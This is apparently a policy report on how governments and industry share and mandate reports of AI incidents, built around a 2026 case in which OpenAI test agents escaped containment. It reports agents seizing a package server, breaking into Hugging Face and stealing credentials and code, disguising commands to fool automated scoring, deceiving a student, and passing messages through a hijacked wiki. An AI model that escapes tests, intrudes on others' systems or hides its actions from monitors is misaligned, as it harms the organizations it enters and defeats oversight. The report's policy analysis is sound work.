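On July 1, 2026, DHS announced a replacement in the Federal Register, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI). *Establishment of the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience* (2026), Rural Health Information Hub's summary of the official notice, describes an advisory body that makes recommendations to the Secretary of Homeland Security through CISA's director. CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical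 infrastructure cybersecurity* quotes a passage of the notice in which DHS promises forums where officials and companies can review current threats and discuss possible vulnerabilities.

That is useful work, but it differs from handling an incident. A council could recommend that laboratories isolate their tests better, but a company that has found a suspicious hostname and is trying to identify an intruder needs to reach someone that day.

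ANCHOR-CI could still give AI developers a place on a council, which they have lacked. CIPAC's councils largely followed the country's 16 critical infrastructure sectors. ANCHOR-CI adds regional councils, as well as industry councils for industries that serve several sectors. Kelly Rae Murray, a former CISA official, writes in HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI* that cloud providers, data center operators and advanced technology firms did not fit naturally into the old structure. An industry council could include them if CISA approves the council and each of its members. The notice leaves many procedures to future bylaws.

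People disagree about whether CISA should have that much control. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that this control could let the agency convene people faster as threats emerge, without waiting for an industry to reach consensus. Murray, who now runs a nonprofit that coordinates across sectors, warns that it could add bureaucracy and make discussions in the councils less candid. OpenAI's agents were active at Hugging Face for less than five days, so an arrangement that takes weeks to convene would have been too slow.

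The most common complaint concerns liability. Smart Cities Dive reports that ANCHOR-CI lacks the liability protections that had encouraged companies to speak freely under CIPAC. Errol Weiss, the chief security officer of the health sector's ISAC, said that companies had relied on those protections for "candid, strategic conversations about sensitive vulnerabilities". Jennifer Lyn Walker of the WaterISAC, the water sector's center, was also concerned about their absence, and about ANCHOR-CI's limited term of two years. (DHS can renew it any number of times.)

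ANCHOR-CI is exempt from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which opens the meetings of government advisory bodies to the public. CyberScoop calls this a key difference from CIPAC, but Smart Cities Dive and Murray indicate that CIPAC had the same exemption. The exemption keeps meetings private, but it does not stop a regulator who attended from acting on what a company admitted there.

The 2015 Act fills part of the gap, but more general conversation would remain unprotected. If a laboratory told an ANCHOR-CI council that its staff had let a test continue after an alert, the other members could learn a lot, but the admission would probably not count as an indicator under the Act.

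### A White House task force without CISA

On October 4, 2026, President Trump announced another body, the "Super Intelligence Force", named after his preferred term for artificial intelligence. Its job is to coordinate the government's dealings with infrastructure operators, AI companies and civil society groups, according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026).

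CISA has had no visible part in the task force. A month after the announcement, *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts expected CISA's absence to cause trouble when the task force tried to work with infrastructure operators. CISA wrote the playbook, manages ANCHOR-CI and already works with many of these operators, so the task force will have to either use CISA's contacts or build its own.

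The task force's work also overlaps with the AI-ISAC's, because its November discussion of incident reporting, relayed by EconoTimes, covered both infrastructure operators and AI developers. Andersen said in February that the government wanted to avoid duplicating private efforts. It now also has to keep its own programs from duplicating each other. A hospital that finds an AI agent in its network might not know whether to contact CISA, the FBI or the task force, or to wait for the AI-ISAC.

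### Whether existing centers could do the job

The IT-ISAC, the technology industry's center, thinks the country doesn't need an AI-ISAC. *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, its response to the Action Plan, argues that AI is one of many tools attackers use. Nobody has set up an ISAC for phishing or custom malware. An ISAC is valuable partly because it looks at all the threats its members face and helps them decide which to deal with first.

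The IT-ISAC adds that its members already discuss AI threats in dedicated forums, that other centers also monitor these threats, and that the centers exchange information through the National Council of ISACs. The government can now use existing channels to share any intelligence it has about AI-driven attacks.

This argument is persuasive when applied to attackers like GTG-1002. A bank deciding which domains to block doesn't much care whether a person or a model registered them, and a separate AI-ISAC would give its security team one more feed to read. The argument isn't wrong just because the IT-ISAC has an interest in avoiding a new competitor for members and attention.

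The argument works less well for a laboratory's own agent, because it assumes that an attacker is using AI as a tool. In the July case, OpenAI needed Hugging Face's indicators more than any other organization did, because the agents were OpenAI's. An existing ISAC could pass a question to OpenAI if OpenAI were a member, but the ISAC's staff would need to know that the laboratories were worth asking. According to Cybersecurity Dive's *ISACs confront AI’s promise and peril for threat intelligence-sharing*, the National Council has considered a working group on AI, but the group would focus on how ISACs can use the technology responsibly.

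### Who should belong to a new one

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, want an AI-ISAC but object to the government's version because, as they read it, the Action Plan serves infrastructure operators that use AI and leaves out the companies that develop it. That reading may be too strict, since the plan describes where the information should go and nothing in its wording prevents a developer from joining or sending reports. Still, a center that DHS builds around water companies and banks could easily open without AI developers.

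Their own list of members has three groups:

- the developers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI
- the large cloud services of Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle
- the National Security Agency, the FBI, CISA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence

The agencies would tell companies who was targeting them and warn them about unpatched flaws and continuing operations. The companies would contribute incident reports and details of new attack methods.

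Banerjee and Aarne worry mainly about attackers who tamper with a model, for example by planting text in its training data so that it later misbehaves on command. They doubt that existing antitrust protections cover sharing information about such attacks, and want DHS to create an explicit safe harbor for it. Their doubt is reasonable, since an attacker who posts misleading text on a public website may never break into a computer. But DHS probably could not fix the problem alone, because Congress wrote the antitrust exemption in the 2015 Act and would most likely have to extend it.

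They list misaligned AI agents among those who might carry out such tampering, so a report that agents had seized a server inside OpenAI would be relevant to their center. But they propose only developers, cloud companies and agencies as members. An organization that an agent breaks into will probably be none of these, and Hugging Face is not among the proposed members.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues, who favor a global exchange led by industry, take a friendlier view of the government's plan. Because the AI-ISAC would spread information across all the critical sectors, they think it resembles their exchange more than it does an ordinary ISAC, and that it could become the basis for one if an international version proved legally too difficult. They see four obstacles:

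1. Existing ISACs often deal with more than cybersecurity. With an equally broad remit, the AI-ISAC could spread its staff and money too thinly.
2. Its funding would depend on the federal budget, which is a poor guarantee for work that has to continue for years.
3. Companies may not want to give a government-led program private material such as chat logs and the written reasoning of models.
4. Agents act across borders, so a national center would see only part of what they do.

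Privacy would be the hardest of these obstacles to overcome for reports about customers, because the laboratory has promised to protect their conversations. A test agent has no customer, so its logs are easier to share once the laboratory has removed any data the agent took from other people. Borders are still a major obstacle for test agents, though. AISI ran its tests in Britain, and one of its agents tried to deceive a student in Texas. A US center could have helped Demir only if it had an arrangement with AISI or Britain's national CERT.

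### A fusion center or a seventeenth sector

Other proposals give the government a larger role. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) argues for a fusion center devoted to AI threats. In the US, a fusion center is an office where agencies pool intelligence, often with outside partners. The article happened to appear on July 15, after the Hugging Face intrusion had ended but before it was announced.

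Her example is a dispute from the month before. On June 12 the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because of a way around their safeguards that Anthropic considered narrow. Access returned on June 30. Hersman thinks the two sides had no shared facts and no agreed procedure, so they made up the rules as they went along. She expects the next such crisis to involve biology, where channels between government and industry barely exist and much of the intelligence about hostile groups is highly classified. (Cybersecurity, she notes, is better organized.)

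Hersman cites related proposals from two Washington institutes. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy suggests a "federal fusion point for AI risk information", and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology wants the government to share national security intelligence with AI developers.

These proposals address a real gap, but largely a different one from the gap in July. They assume that the government has information about dangerous people that laboratories need. In the Hugging Face case, another company needed information that was in a laboratory's own logs. The events of June may also make laboratories warier of such a center. After seeing the government take a rival's models off the market, a laboratory may hesitate to tell officials that its own model has broken into someone's database.

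A report published in August instead calls on the government to designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector and make CISA the lead agency for protecting models and data centers (Johnson, 2026, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*). AI companies would then get access to federal services and tools.

If the AI-ISAC serves the critical infrastructure sectors, designating AI as one of them would bring the developers in and settle Banerjee and Aarne's objection. It would also give CISA a clear reason to keep an emergency contact at every large laboratory. But much would depend on how the government defined the sector. A company like Hugging Face, which hosts other people's models, would have a good claim to belong, while a law firm or a small manufacturer would have none, even though an escaped agent could end up in its network just as easily.

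### How experts rank information sharing

Information sharing has wide support among people who work on AI security, according to *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). The paper draws on structured interviews and a later workshop with more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society. The participants identified areas where progress would improve AI security and ranked them separately by importance and cost-effectiveness. Subject specialists then wrote up each area.

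| Rank | Most important | Most cost-effective |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A national strategy to deter theft and sabotage of AI | A resource hub for AI security |
| 2 | **Information and incident sharing** | Specifications for top-tier security testing |
| 3 | Permission frameworks for AI agents | Incident response frameworks and playbooks |
| 4 | Hardware protection for AI systems while they run | Risk management for AI agents |
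| 5 | Research on generating secure code | Threat models for AI systems that attack their own hosts |
| 6 | Public-private partnerships | **Information and incident sharing** |

The difference between second and sixth place makes sense, because a resource hub is mostly a website, while a sharing system needs staff, legal agreements and trust. The fifth item on the cost-effectiveness list looks like good foresight, since OpenAI's agents attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure for part of the summer.

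The group was small and chosen for its expertise, so its views don't necessarily represent those of the whole field. Three of the paper's authors also work for Irregular, the evaluator whose test environments let Anthropic's agents reach real companies. The paper discloses that Irregular helped design the interviews and workshop and could profit from several of the recommendations, including the specifications for security testing. Independent reviewers at RAND, a research institute, checked for bias. Information sharing is not among the examples of recommendations that would bring Irregular business, so its high rank is probably more reliable than that of security testing.

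On design, the experts leaned slightly toward Banerjee and Aarne's position over the IT-ISAC's. Gekker and colleagues describe this priority as building "dedicated, trusted systems" for AI laboratories, the rest of industry and government. The ranking does not settle who should run such a system, or whether a company that belongs to none of these groups could use it.

### The laboratories' own agreement

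The largest developers already have a private channel for sharing threat information. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025 the forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about flaws in their models and safeguards, threats to their systems, and potentially dangerous capabilities.

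In principle, those subjects cover what OpenAI learned on July 5, when its responders found that test agents had taken over the package server. The channel also avoids the problem of reporting to a regulator, because the government isn't part of it. Banerjee and Aarne consider the government's absence a weakness, along with the lack of legal protection for sensitive commercial information, but they see the agreement as a sign that the companies recognize the need to coordinate.

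There is little public evidence that the agreement made a difference in the summer of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic are both members, but neither has mentioned a warning between them before OpenAI's public announcement. OpenAI may have sent one in confidence, but if so, it did not prompt Anthropic to search its records any sooner.

The agreement is between members, so affected organizations that are not members cannot use it. Hugging Face could not have used it to ask OpenAI a question, even though OpenAI would have been a party to it.

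### Asking whose agent it was

On July 14 the possible channels looked like this:

| Channel | Did it exist? | Could Hugging Face have asked? | Would OpenAI have received the question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA, using its playbook | Yes | Yes | Only if CISA thought to ask laboratories |
| IT-ISAC or another existing center | Yes | If it was a member | If it was a member |
| Frontier Model Forum | Yes | No | Yes |
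| ANCHOR-CI | For two weeks | No, it gives advice | No |
| White House task force | No | Probably not, since it coordinates policy | Unclear |
| AI-ISAC, as in the Action Plan | No | Unclear | Unclear |
| AI-ISAC, as Banerjee and Aarne propose | No | Through the FBI or CISA | Yes |
| Fusion center | No | Probably through an agency | Probably |
| AI as a critical infrastructure sector | No | Probably, through CISA | Probably |

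CISA was the best option open to Hugging Face that day, but the company went to the FBI instead. Banerjee and Aarne's center would include the FBI and OpenAI but not Hugging Face. Their design might still have worked, but only if an FBI agent had seen the report as something to raise with AI developers as well as evidence against a criminal.

Suppose Hugging Face had already found the hostname of OpenAI's package server in its logs. It could have sent the center a short question with that hostname, the account at the outside storage service and the dates of the intrusion. The center would have removed Hugging Face's name, labeled the question TLP:AMBER and asked a security contact at each large laboratory whether anyone recognized the details. Someone at OpenAI would have recognized the company's own server, and the company could have stopped its test up to five days earlier. Because every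 laboratory would have received the same question, Hugging Face would not have had to confront a customer.

The center would need a public address for reports, staff who know when to suspect a test, and a current list of contacts at the laboratories. The affected organization would not need to be a member, so in that respect the center would have to work more like a national CERT than an ISAC. Hugging Face, an AI company with a capable security team, could probably have joined any group it liked. But the company whose database Opus 4.7 entered had not noticed the intrusion, and would have been very unlikely to pay for membership in an AI-ISAC.

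The laboratories would also have to answer. If the center received no replies, it couldn't tell whether five laboratories had searched their logs and found nothing or had never read the message. The center should ask each laboratory to confirm that it has searched and to say which logs and dates it covered. A laboratory could still lie, but a false written statement is riskier for it than silence. Having to confirm a search would also make it harder for a laboratory to keep assuming, as OpenAI did in early July, that it had already fixed the problem.

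## Mandatory incident reports in Europe and the United States

Only a law can make a laboratory answer when a sharing center asks it to search its logs. The European Union and California already require AI developers to report certain incidents to the government. New York will do the same from January 1, 2027, and a federal rule for US critical infrastructure still needs White House approval. None of these laws clearly required OpenAI to report the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face.

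| Law | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline | Who receives the report | Must the recipient tell the affected organization? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Makers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | A serious incident | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Makers of high-risk AI systems | A serious incident linked to the system | 15 days at most | National authorities, or the AI Office for some systems | No |
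| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier (the most advanced) models | A critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | The Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | No |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Developers of frontier models | The same, including a reasonable belief that one has occurred | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | No |
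| US, CIRCIA (rule pending) | Critical infrastructure organizations that suffer an incident | A qualifying cyber incident or a ransom payment | 72 hours; 24 hours for a ransom | CISA | It usually files the report itself |

It is less clear whether the authorities *may* warn an affected organization. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue that governments should have the power to pass information to vulnerable companies where appropriate, and criticize some state laws for restricting what a state can share.

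### Europe's deadlines for general-purpose models

The AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, for example through cyberattacks or AI that escapes human control. Article 55 requires these companies to track serious incidents and report them, with possible fixes, to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

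The Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show how they comply, replaces "without undue delay" with a number of days. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives the two shortest deadlines, and The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* gives the longest:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
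- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment

After the first report, the developer must send updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports cover the chain of events, the harm, the affected parties and the root cause, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. Signatories must also monitor the news and incident databases for signs of problems, and give outsiders a clear way to report them. An organization that has found an agent in its network could use this channel if it knows which developer to contact.

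The Commission published a reporting template in November 2025. It makes clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes. This should reassure some lawyers, though an affected organization could presumably still sue over the intrusion itself.

### Whether the break-in counts in Europe

The Hugging Face case looks like a serious cybersecurity breach, but it fits the AI Act's own definition of a serious incident less comfortably. The amended text, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lists four results that make an incident serious:

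- death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Nobody was hurt, and no critical infrastructure is known to have stopped working. The theft of passwords and private code might count as serious harm to property. Fundamental rights would matter mainly if the agents took personal data.

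The Act may not apply to the test at all, which is a bigger obstacle. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that takes place before a model reaches the market. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, a commentary for the think tank cep, Küsters concludes that the case probably falls outside the reporting rules, because the model was unreleased and Article 55 applies to providers of models already on the market. He calls the gap structural, since developers run their most demanding tests before release. He points out that independent accident investigators in aviation also cover test flights.

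His argument is strong for the research model, which did most of the damage and which OpenAI never planned to release. Article 2(6) might also exclude that model if OpenAI developed it solely for scientific research. His argument is weaker for the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. If Sol was already on the European market in early July, OpenAI was not testing it before release, although a lawyer could reply that the version with its safeguards off never went on sale.

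Article 2(8) does not exclude "testing in real world conditions" from the Act. OpenAI meant to run a closed test, but its agents spent more than four days in a real company's systems. A regulator could argue that this brought the test back under the Act. Küsters wants the Commission to settle the question through the Code, guidance or a separate mechanism, which seems better than letting the next company that has an accident decide.

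### What the Commission has confirmed

Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that Commission officials said on July 31 that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told them about their incidents before going public. OpenAI worked out on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible and announced it on July 21, so the Commission must have heard within about a day, well inside the five-day deadline. Anthropic had identified its incidents by July 24 and published on July 30. A five-day deadline would have expired on July 29, but the officials did not say when Anthropic briefed them.

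One of the officials added that the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up "more formally", which suggests the briefings were not formal Article 55 reports. Neither OpenAI nor the Commission appears to have announced such a report about Hugging Face since.

OpenAI did file a report on a different incident. In spring 2026, its agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to one another, writing about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers found the posts. According to Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed on September 7 that OpenAI had sent a report but would not say when. The date matters because, as The Next Web points out, OpenAI's leaders had known about the incident for weeks before the company said anything publicly.

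OpenAI filed a report on the wiki incident, in which nobody has shown measurable harm, but may not have filed one on the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's own procedures may have contributed to the difference. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, the company treated the wiki incident as a case of misalignment but followed its usual security playbook for the Hugging Face incident.

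Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able under these rules to fine a model's provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office unit that exercises this power had 36 people on that date, according to The Next Web.

### High-risk systems after the Digital Omnibus

Article 73 separately requires makers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report serious incidents. The maker must report as soon as it has established a link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. Under the original wording in the European Union's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024), the report goes to the authorities of the country where the incident occurred. Those authorities must notify the Commission immediately.

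The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the EU published on July 24, 2026, delays much of the law around this duty. According to Pustozerova and colleagues, Article 73 has applied since August 2, 2026, but the requirements for high-risk systems now start on December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system. They add that a company that builds a system on its own general-purpose model now reports to the AI Office instead of the national authorities. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists the AI Office's wider enforcement role among the main changes.

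Article 73 did not cover the Hugging Face case, because a test agent that looks for software flaws is not a high-risk product on the market and the duty did not yet apply in July. The article would matter more if an outsider hijacked an agent sold for a use such as triaging emergency patients, and people were seriously harmed.

### California's threshold

SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, took effect on January 1, 2026. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if they believe there is an imminent threat of death or injury, CalMatters (2025) reports. The law covers four kinds of incident. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes the three that depend on actual harm, and Arnold and Llerena discuss the fourth.

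| Critical safety incident | The Hugging Face case |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and this leads to death or injury | Misses: nobody was hurt |
| A catastrophic risk comes true, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Misses by a wide margin |
| A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury | Misses: OpenAI arguably lost control, but nobody was hurt |
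| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce that behavior, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Unclear |

An incident must meet every condition of the fourth category to qualify. In July, Arnold and Llerena were unsure whether the agents had deceived OpenAI, because public accounts did not show whether the agents had tried to hide anything. METR's August 26 report supplied some of the missing evidence by describing at least 96 transcripts in which an agent had disguised the command it ran. But those agents were trying to fool the automated scoring, and a lawyer could dispute whether scoring counts as "monitoring".

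People also disagree about the exception for tests. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exception as covering only tests designed to elicit the deception in question, which is closer to the law's wording. OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking, so the exception would not cover deception.

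The remaining condition is catastrophic risk, which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest to meet. The agents showed they could break into a company without being told to, but that is far less serious than killing 50 people. Arnold and Llerena object to the condition itself, because a government often needs the report to judge how large the risk was.

Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. He said this 16 days before METR published its evidence of falsified logs. A spokesperson later told the newspaper that the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

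OpenAI could still have sent a report voluntarily, but Snow's statement does not show whether it did. According to KQED, an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in contact with law enforcement and other government authorities, but did not name Cal OES. Outsiders would struggle to check, because the reports are exempt from public-records requests and Cal OES publishes only a yearly anonymized summary, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

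Two lesser-known provisions come closer to what Hugging Face needed. Members of the public can report critical safety incidents through the same system as developers. Hugging Face could have tried this in July, but it would have had to describe the incident without knowing which model was involved. Large developers must also send Cal OES summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, every three months by default. These summaries cover unreleased models, but they may never mention a particular break-in.

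### New York's shorter deadline

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to Davis Polk. The act uses California's definition of a critical safety incident, as does a similar Illinois law, SB 315. The Hugging Face case would therefore have raised the same doubts in New York if the act had been in force.

New York's law differs mostly in its deadline. A developer has 72 hours to report an incident and must do so whenever it reasonably believes one has occurred, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. A new office, funded by fees on developers, will enforce the law and issue rules.

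According to IRMI, which publishes material on risk and insurance, a report contains the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. Officials could learn from the last item that an unreleased model might be involved. But the list does not include the affected organization's name, a server address or a stolen account, so a developer could complete the report without giving anyone anything to search for.

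### A federal rule for victims

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in March 2022 and left the details to CISA. The agency proposed a rule in April 2024, then missed an October 2025 deadline to finish it. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the final rule went to the White House for review on October 1, 2026, and was still there on November 10. For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

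CIRCIA places the duty to report on the organizations that become victims of an incident, according to the law firm Wiley in *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). In the July case, that would be Hugging Face, but it is uncertain whether the rule would cover a company that hosts AI models, because the government has not published the final text. CISA held meetings in June to gather more views on the proposal. In *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026) expect the meetings to offer clues to the changes.

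OpenAI was also a victim, because its agents had taken over its package server. If the rule had been in force and covered both companies, CISA could have received two reports. OpenAI's responders confirmed the takeover on July 5, so its report would have been due on July 8, the day the agents escaped onto the internet. Hugging Face cut the agents off on July 13 and would have had to report by July 16.

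Neither report would have stopped the break-in, since OpenAI did not know where its agents would go next. But if both had included the package server's hostname, an analyst at CISA could have matched them on July 16, four days before the companies did. This is the best argument for the law, which was not written with AI agents in mind. The match would have depended on both companies noticing something, and on OpenAI treating the takeover as a reportable incident instead of an outage it had fixed.

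CISA introduced a more detailed reporting form on November 9, partly to help it spot connections between incidents that look separate. Organizations use the form to list techniques from MITRE's catalog, which would work well for the Hugging Face intrusion. They also state whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider threat, and a laboratory reporting its own agent might be unsure whether to choose "hacking" or "insider".

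### Why breach laws start with the victim

California also requires companies to reveal when hackers have breached their data, as KQED notes, and most countries with privacy laws have a similar requirement. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, gives the organization in charge of personal data 72 hours after learning of a breach to tell a regulator.

These laws exist mainly to protect the people whose data is stored. The organization that holds the data knows who they are and how to reach them, and it decided how well to protect their records. The intruder won't notify them, so lawmakers require the organization to report the breach. The deadline normally runs from when the organization discovers it.

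Breach laws generally do not require an AI developer to notify an organization merely because the developer's agent broke into its systems, even though the developer is able to do so. The company whose database Claude Opus 4.7 entered could not have reported the breach before July 27, because it did not know about it until Anthropic contacted it that day. If the database contained personal data, Anthropic's message may also have started a legal deadline to report the breach, leaving the company about three days to understand an intrusion that Anthropic itself had only just found.

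Breach laws would help even less in the Hugging Face case, because they cover personal data and the agents are known to have taken passwords, keys and private code. In July it was still unclear whether the agents had also taken customer data.

### When each report would have been due

Suppose that every law had been in force in July 2026 and had covered the incident. The deadlines would have been these:

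| Report | Start of the clock | Due | What had already happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI to CISA, about its own server | July 5 | July 8 | Agents were reaching the internet again |
| Hugging Face to CISA | July 13 | July 16 | Hugging Face announced the break-in that day |
| OpenAI to New York | July 20 | July 23 | OpenAI had told Hugging Face and the public |
| OpenAI to the AI Office | July 20 | July 25 | OpenAI had briefed the Commission |
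| OpenAI to California | July 20 | August 4 | Hugging Face had published its timeline |

The three AI laws would have done little to speed up disclosure, because OpenAI went public within a day of the match. They might have mattered more for the German wiki incident, which OpenAI's leaders kept to themselves for weeks. They might also have mattered in May, when agents used other people's Hugging Face accounts, but only with a much lower reporting threshold than any of the laws has now.

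### The case for compulsion

Arnold and Llerena think the duty to report an incident should depend on what a government would learn from it. They suggest covering unexpected events, signs of advanced ability in fields such as hacking and biology, and safety or security failures, even if nobody has been harmed. They also want the laws to cover unreleased models and to let officials investigate when a report leaves out something important. Companies that volunteer information currently draw more scrutiny than those that don't.

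OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047, a stricter California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, but in August 2026 the company asked the state to strengthen SB 53, citing its own July incident, as Goryachev describes. A developer that has already disclosed an incident has an obvious interest in making its competitors do the same, but the request is still good evidence that a developer can prefer a rule for everyone to being the only one that discloses incidents. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident, though he has an interest in defending his own bill.

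A penalty has to be large to overcome the reasons for silence. In the earlier illustration, a developer that reports its own agent loses 10 points and gains 1, so silence leaves it 9 points better off. A penalty changes its decision only if

chance of discovery × penalty > 9

If outsiders uncover one in ten hidden incidents, the penalty must exceed 90 points. The true chance of discovery may well be lower, since at least two of the organizations that Anthropic's agents entered had not noticed. A fine of 3 percent of worldwide turnover might still be enough, but a small fixed fine seems unlikely to be.

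Mandatory reporting can also discourage developers from looking for incidents. California's reporting deadline runs from when a developer discovers an incident, so a developer that never searches its old test records never has to report the incidents in them. Arnold and Llerena see the same problem with risk assessments. If only an assessment can trigger a report, a company has a reason to skip the assessment or do it badly, so they want the law to set minimum requirements. For runaway agents, the law could require developers to search their test logs, as Anthropic did voluntarily in July.

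### The case against it

Most of the practical objections come from companies that CIRCIA would cover. Businesses that commented on the proposed rule warned that its broad definition of an incident would flood CISA with reports of minor events, according to a copy of Wiley's alert on Mondaq. They also objected to handing over so much sensitive information just after an attack. A law that covered every AI agent that strays outside its test could have a similar effect, because developers' cautious legal departments might report hundreds of doubtful cases.

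Duplicate reporting is another common complaint. A GAO panel heard that one incident at a utility can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definitions (Ampyx Cyber, *CIRCIA Harmonization*). Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said in September that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting CIRCIA to existing rules (Federal News Network, *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting*, 2026). A week later, Wiley was still advising companies to raise the issue with the White House (*Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, 2026).

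State AI laws add more reporting requirements. The Trump administration wants one federal law instead, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* points out that New York's separate deadline conflicts with that aim. California has a partial remedy, because Cal OES can accept compliance with a federal reporting standard in place of its own. In the hypothetical July case, OpenAI would have filed a report with each of four governments or agencies, but none of those filings would have required anyone to contact the owner of the Organization 1 account.

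Compulsory reports can also be slow or guarded. The Commission can fine a company for supplying incomplete information, and its spokesperson wants reports to be "quite precise and accurate" about remedies, so a careful lawyer will want to hold the report until the last permitted day. Anthropic's public account in July was quick but partly wrong, and the company could correct it in September without having to answer to a regulator.

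Arnold and Llerena accept part of this objection. They would let a company send a simple notice first and the full report after it has dealt with the incident, and would use periodic reports for less urgent matters. They think many incidents like the one at Hugging Face could be reported on a relaxed deadline. That is reasonable for a government trying to understand AI, but an organization whose stolen passwords are still in circulation needs to know the same day. A law could give companies a day or two to tell the affected organization and several weeks to explain the incident to the regulator. In July, Anthropic took no more than three days to notify the affected organizations it could reach.

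## The SAFE proposal: confidential reports of agent failures and near misses

An industry group has drafted similar voluntary rules, under which a company tells the affected organization as soon as possible and publishes an explanation later. The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) would collect confidential reports of incidents involving AI agents and turn them into advice for everyone else. It would also collect reports of near misses, which are events that could have harmed others but did not. The reporting laws mostly don't cover these.

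The Open Secure AI Alliance, which the chipmaker Nvidia convened in late July 2026, proposed SAFE on August 4, when the alliance had more than 120 member organizations. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) presents the draft as a request for comments, so outsiders can suggest changes. People from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Nvidia, Red Hat and other members wrote the draft. One of those other members, Hugging Face, had shut OpenAI's agents out of its systems three weeks earlier.

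### What a member would report, and when

Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) lists three kinds of reportable incident: an AI system enters or exploits someone else's system without authorization, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator begins to suspect that the activity is unauthorized. Members would also report certain near misses.

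Developers have to report regardless of the agent's intent, even if the agent believed its surroundings were simulated. They can offer that belief as an explanation. The drafters probably had Anthropic's July account in mind.

This threshold is much lower than those in the European, Californian and New York laws. It would have covered the events of May 26, when OpenAI's agents used strangers' Hugging Face accounts, if someone at OpenAI had noticed. The takeover of the package server is less clear-cut because the server belonged to OpenAI, but it might have counted as a near miss.

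Axios and Cybersecurity Dive give these deadlines:

| Deadline | What the member does |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notifies affected organizations |
| 72 hours | Notifies customers of a credible exposure of their data |
| Four business days | Sends SAFE a first confidential report |
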